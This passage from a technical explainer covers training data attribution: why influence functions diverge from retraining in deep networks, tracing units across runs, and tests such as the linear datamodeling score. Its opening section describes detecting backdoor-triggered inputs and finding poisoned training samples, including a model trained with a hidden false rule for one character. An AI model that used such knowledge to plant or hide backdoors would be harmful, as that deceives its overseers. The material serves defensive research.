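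It is also slow. Checking one prompt took about 12 seconds for the smaller language model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. The researchers therefore suggest running a fast detector first, then using this one to check the flagged inputs.

The method can flag an input even when there has been no attack. It also detects adversarial images and pictures unlike the training data, although some simpler detectors did slightly better on the latter when the difference was small. In another test, a language model had learned to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a false rule for one called Bob. With only Alice's sums as trusted samples, the method separated the two characters perfectly, though both gave answers of "True" or "False". The score therefore reflects a difference in how the network reaches its output, and someone still has to check whether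 that difference is a fault.

The method doesn't identify the units or training samples behind an anomaly. If the training data is available, an analyst could compute the same correlations between a flagged input and the training samples. Poisoned samples should correlate strongly with the flagged input because they depend on the same weights. The researchers did not test this on training samples, but they did get better results when they compared new inputs with one another. This supports the idea, since they attribute the improvement partly to triggered inputs whose losses rise and fall together.

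## Why unit-level attribution fails in deep networks, and how it is tested

An influence score for a unit predicts how that unit would differ if the network had been trained on different data. The prediction is usually close in a linear model but can be badly wrong in a deep network. Some causes of this error affect every kind of attribution, and others arise only when the target is a single unit.

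### Many minima and early stopping

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, comparing influence scores with the results of retraining. The first network tested had five hidden neurons, few enough to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without it. Widening a similar network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little difference, so most of the error had another source. The loss curved more steeply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line extrapolation from the trained weights less accurate.

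The researchers then tested larger image classifiers, all trained with weight decay. The table gives rank correlations over the 40 training images with the highest scores, for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | | |
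| LeNet (44,000 parameters on MNIST) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The scores were mostly more accurate for the test image with the highest loss, which is useful for tracing errors. In the small network, they were also more accurate for the most influential training images than for those further down the ranking. The lower-ranked images had similar scores, so they would be harder to rank with any method.

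On ImageNet, the correlations for ResNet-50 were below 0.15, but this result is weak evidence about the scores because the retraining was unreliable. Two extra passes over all the images changed the loss on one of the two test photographs by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of leaving out one of the 1.2 million images. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

Their retraining started from the trained weights, and when they checked this against retraining from scratch, the correlations were much the same. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the starting point can matter a great deal. They split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

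The warm-start gap arises because many sets of weights can fit the same data. Suppose a linear unit with two weights starts at (0, 0). Sample P has input (1, 1), sample Q has input (1, 0), and both have a target of 2. Training on both samples ends at (2, 0), while retraining from scratch on P alone ends at (1, 1), so including Q raised the first weight from 1 to 2. But if training continues from (2, 0) without Q, the weights don't change, because the error on P is already zero. The influence function also gives Q a score of zero, because Q's gradient is zero at (2, 0).

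Damping causes the proximity gap by holding the weights near their trained values, and stopping training early causes the non-convergence gap. In the earlier example with one weight $w$ and targets of 1, 1 and 4, suppose training stops at $w=1$, short of the minimum at 2. If the analyst removes the third sample and trains to convergence, the weight stays at 1 because the extra training raises it by 1 and losing the sample lowers it by 1. This hides the sample's effect, which the influence function, calculated at the stopping point, correctly gives as −1.

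The last two parts are the errors from treating the network as linear and from approximating the inverse Hessian. The three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement in neural networks trained for regression, image reconstruction, image classification and language modelling. Influence functions therefore estimated a quantity other than the effect of retraining, and did so quite accurately.

Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ as the weights where training stopped, it describes the weights that minimise:

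$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data. For a squared-error loss, $D_i$ is half the squared change in the output for sample $i$. The second term rewards a higher loss on sample $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$. The table shows how well influence estimates for MNIST classifiers matched each kind of retraining and the PBRF:

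| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each value is a rank correlation across 20 images, removed one at a time, so any value between about −0.45 and 0.45 could be due to chance. The difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

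Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions measure something other than the effect of removing a sample, rather than being inherently fragile, and that this measurement is still useful for finding mislabelled samples. But to explain a fault, an analyst needs to know whether it would have arisen without the sample. The PBRF describes how the trained network would change if someone made it worse on that sample while preserving its other outputs. This can suggest which samples might have caused the fault, but can't confirm that they did. The PBRF also constrains the network's internal units less than its outputs, because its first term does not penalise two units for exchanging roles if the outputs stay the same.

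The PBRF has since become a standard for judging estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies scores for groups of samples, uses it in place of retraining. A good result on such a test means that the estimate is numerically accurate, but it is not evidence that removing the group would cure a fault.

### The path through training

An influence function uses only the weights at one point in training. An analyst who has the whole run can instead differentiate through every update. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this as a recursion. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change as training gives sample $z$ less weight. For plain gradient descent with batches of size $B$:

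$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch, and the last term applies only when the batch contains $z$. The first term carries the sample's earlier effects forward and adjusts them for the curvature at each later step. For the linear unit trained on samples A, B and C, the recursion gives A an effect of 0.125, which matches retraining, whereas the record of updates gave 0.25.

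MAGIC, a method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backwards through the training run from the final loss and computes the derivative of that loss with respect to every sample's weight at once. These derivatives are exact for that run, but they describe only small changes in a sample's weight, so they may not predict the effect of removing the sample.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MathaMAGICal*, using language models with 86 and 152 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on web text and arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, separate arithmetic facts, descriptions in words, and code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. They measured the loss on problems of the missing type and scored blocks of 512 tokens by their influence on that loss.

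The attribution scores were checked with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across subsets of the data. The LDS is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

The calculation failed for the full run of the smaller model because the backward signal grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, which is more than the usual 32-bit format can hold, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the signal fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is no better than chance with 12 subsets each.

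The scores were accurate over short stretches of training. The researchers trained the larger model for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints and compared the scores with 48 retrainings per checkpoint, each leaving out 1% of the blocks. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the one where the model had just begun to solve the problems. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. A first-order estimate can miss interactions between updates, and longer windows contain more updates. Batch size also affected the results, and the experiments do not fully separate its effect from that of the number of steps.

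Following the updates mattered even within a short window. MAGIC, which does this, scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the windows where both methods were tested. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, the simplest relative of TracIn, scored between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same windows.

Even an accurate ranking of the most influential blocks in one run was almost useless for another. Changing only the batch size, optimiser or damping and scoring the same blocks again gave rank correlations of between −0.01 and 0.09 with the original scores. Rankings from different random seeds agreed no better.

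The types of data with extreme scores were much more stable across runs than the particular samples. Worked examples and arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were just as common among the most harmful 5%, so the scores showed that the loss was sensitive to these formats, but not that the formats helped on average. An analyst can therefore generalise more safely about types of training data than about particular samples.

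These experiments measured the loss of the whole model. A window test for a single unit would have to predict how that unit changes, and it would give no information about a unit that had finished forming before the window began.

### Chance differences between runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so repeating it on the same dataset gives a different network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define attribution as predicting how a change to the data alters the distribution of outcomes over many runs. The usual approach is to predict only the change in the mean.

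Removing a group of samples can have a large effect on a unit without changing its mean contribution. Suppose a unit contributes 5 to the wrong answer in every training run that includes the group. Without the group, it contributes 0 in half the runs and 10 in the other half. The mean is still 5, but the unit's contribution now depends on chance. A developer who retrained once without the group might conclude that removing it had cured the fault or doubled it.

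To predict such changes without retraining on each altered dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several networks on the full data. They use the recursion to estimate what each network would have been without the sample, then compare the two sets of outcomes. In a small regression problem, one training point had the largest effect on the mean prediction. Removing its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also picked out MNIST images whose removal should change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

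The same work partly defends influence functions by showing that they approximate the result of differentiating through a sufficiently long training run, under certain assumptions that don't include a convex loss. This helps explain why the scores can be useful in networks that violate the assumptions of the original derivation, but it doesn't make the ranking from one run valid for another.

### Finding the same unit again

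To measure how removing samples affected the stripe neuron, the analyst has to find that neuron in the retrained network. If the two networks started from different random weights, the neuron's position in the layer doesn't help identify it. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so neuron 96 in one network need not correspond to neuron 96 in the other.

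One way to match neurons between the original and retrained networks is to run the same inputs through both and pair the neurons whose activations are most strongly correlated. This works poorly when one neuron's function is split among several neurons in the retrained network. Suppose the original neuron's activations are 2 for a tiger, 2 for a tabby, and 0 for a horse and a car. In the retrained network, one neuron is active only on the tiger and another only on the tabby, each with an activation of 2. Each has a correlation of 0.58 with the original neuron, although the sum of their activations matches it exactly. An analyst who matched the original to the tiger neuron would wrongly conclude that the removed samples had taught the network to respond to tabbies.

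The problem also occurs outside contrived examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites work in which the algorithm a language model used stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. It also cites a similar finding for SAEs, that individual features varied between training seeds but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. For some units, following a function or a subspace may therefore make more sense than following a single neuron or feature.

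Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in their Pythia retraining by keeping the original seeds and data order, though other heads still appeared to take over the role of one head. Keeping these fixed makes it easier to match units between runs, but the result then applies only to that combination of seed and data order.

SAE features are also hard to attribute to because changing one feature can change which features the next SAE selects. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. One public SAE keeps 16 of its 32,768 features for each token. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in five public pairs of such SAEs and examined the SAE at the next layer. In 74% to 89% of cases, the next SAE selected a different set of features. The features that entered or left the selection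 accounted for most of the change in its activations.

An influence function can't detect such jumps. If a feature is just below the cutoff, its activation and gradient are both zero, so every training sample gets a score of zero, even though a slight change in the weights could make the feature active. The feature's score before selection would be a better target, because it changes smoothly near the cutoff. Li improved predictions of feature activations by recalculating the selection, but this worsened predictions of the language model's output on a grammar test.

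### Several meanings, and effects from below

If a neuron responds to both stripes and barcodes, the same training image can affect the two responses differently. Influence scores add up over the inputs used to measure the neuron, so averaging over everything that activates it mixes these effects. For example, if a training image scores +4 for the barcode response and −1 for the stripe response, weighting the two equally gives an average of +1.5. The image would then look like a cause of the stripe response, even though it weakened that response.

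Measuring the neuron only on the misread tigers removes this error. It does not fully separate the influence of barcode images from that of tiger images, because training on barcodes also changed weights that the network uses to process tigers.

Effects through earlier layers can reverse a score. Take a neuron with a single weight of 2 and an input of 1, so that its activation is 2. Suppose one sample's influence raises the weight by 0.1 and, by changing the layer below, lowers the input by 0.1. For small changes:

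$$\Delta a\approx x\,\Delta w+w\,\Delta x=1\times0.1+2\times(-0.1)=-0.1$$

A score restricted to the neuron's own weights includes only the first part, +0.1, and suggests that the sample strengthened the neuron.

Computing a sample's influence on the activation through all the network's weights includes both its direct effect through the neuron's own weights and its indirect effect through the other weights. But the resulting ranking may consist mainly of images that shaped general edge detectors, so it helps to report the direct and total scores separately. An analyst could test the difference by masking gradients, as in gradient routing, and training the network twice, once with the suspect samples unable to update the neuron's own weights and once with them unable to update any weights.

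### Where a fault acts and where to repair it

The unit that carries a fault may not be the best place to correct it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on facts that language models had learned. To locate a fact, they disrupted the words that named its subject, then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see where this brought back the correct answer. They also edited the weights in different layers to make the model give a new answer. The location found by restoring activations gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit.

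The two procedures measure different things. Restoring an activation shows that information passing through a layer is enough to recover the answer, but an edit may override that answer by changing weights earlier or later in the network. The dispute over memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion involved a related mistake, since switching off the neurons that triggered copying left the pictures recoverable.

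Ablation and retraining can also give conflicting results for the same unit. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which later parts of a language model partly made up for an attention head that researchers had switched off. They compare this with studies of zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, while permanently damaging it caused only a temporary loss. A retrained network has even more opportunity to adapt, because all its weights can adjust to the missing data. A unit may therefore be necessary for an error in the finished network even though training would have produced the same error without that unit.

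### Removal tests and their controls

The most direct test of a ranking is to remove the top-ranked samples, retrain, and measure the unit and the fault again, but the result is hard to interpret without controls.

Removing the same number of random samples shows how much of the change comes from having less data. The comparison must also keep the number of training steps and the mixture of data the same, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks from one type of data at a time and trained for eight passes over the rest, with three seeds for each version:

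| Blocks removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

Removing web text appears to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 57%, so the higher share may explain the gain. The result for worked examples is also ambiguous. They were the only training data in the test's format, so the models may have lost the format, the ability to combine two operations, or both.

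A similarity control addresses this second kind of problem. The analyst picks samples that resemble the test input, without using attribution scores, and removes them. Suppose removing the top-ranked samples lowers a unit's response by 0.20, compared with 0.02 for random samples and 0.18 for similar samples. The ranking has identified relevant data, but a text search would have done almost as well. Chen and colleagues used this kind of control for induction heads, comparing their top-ranked samples with other text containing the same repeated phrases.

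### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test checks only the top of a ranking. The LDS checks whether the scores predict the effects of many different changes to the data. The analyst draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set and predicts the outcome for each, usually by adding up the scores of the samples in it. The analyst then retrains on each subset and compares the order of the predictions with the order of the results:

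$$\text{LDS}=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\operatorname{corr}_{m}\big(\operatorname{rank}G_q(S_m),\ \operatorname{rank}F_q(S_m)\big)$$

$G_q(S_m)$ is the prediction for test input $q$, and $F_q(S_m)$ is the average result over retraining seeds.

For example, suppose four training samples have influence scores of +3, +1, −1 and −2, and the analyst retrains on four pairs of them:

| Samples kept | Predicted sum | Result after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
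|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | −3 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is $1-6\times2/(4\times15)=0.8$. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the correlation, so a high LDS does not guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size.

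Random differences between training runs lower the LDS even if the attribution scores are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $R$ seeds per subset turn a true value $\rho$ into:

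$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43. At that value, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. The averages of 0.43 to 0.50 that Zhu and Cangelosi found on image datasets may therefore partly reflect noise in the retraining.

The usual remedy is to average over more seeds, which takes much more compute because every subset needs the extra training runs. Vary and colleagues instead train two networks per subset, use the differences between them to estimate the noise, and correct the correlation for it. On an image classifier and two language models, they matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed evaluations with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. A separate correction for the limited number of subsets made estimates from 32 subsets about as accurate as the usual calculation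 with 96. Both corrections improve the estimate of how good the attribution scores are, but not the scores themselves.

The noise correction suits an analyst who wants a sample's average effect over many runs. Someone investigating one released network may care about that network's particular history, and a test with a fixed starting point and data order, as in the 100-step windows, would then be better.

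### A test for a single unit

Vary and colleagues define the LDS on model outputs, and Lee and colleagues computed it for the model's loss. Chen and colleagues did measure individual heads after retraining, but they did not correlate predictions with results across random subsets. Nothing in the formula rules out a unit as the target: $F_q(S)$ could be the stripe neuron's contribution to "tiger cat" for a misread tiger. A sound test would need several things beyond that substitution:

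- An ablation in the original network, with random units for comparison, to confirm that the neuron contributes to the error.
- A matching rule that the analyst chooses in advance and tries out on networks retrained with the full data. If the matched neuron varies as much between those networks as it does after the removal of samples, the test can't detect an effect.
- Retraining on random subsets with at least two seeds each, to see whether the scores predict changes in the neuron.
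- Separate removals of the top-ranked samples, random samples, similar-looking samples, and the top-ranked samples for another neuron. The last comparison shows whether the ranking is specific to the stripe neuron.
- Measurements of the error and of the other neurons in every retrained network, in case the function has moved.

The unit and the error need to be measured separately because one may change without the other. If removing the samples corrects the error but leaves the stripe neuron unchanged, the samples probably caused the error through other weights, perhaps those connecting the neuron to the output. If the neuron changes but the error remains, the network may be producing the same error in another way.

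The random-subset part of the test takes 64 training runs (32 subsets with two seeds each), and the four kinds of removal add another 20 (five seeds each). That many runs is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model trained from scratch. For a large model, the analyst could restrict the test to a short period of training in which the unit is changing.
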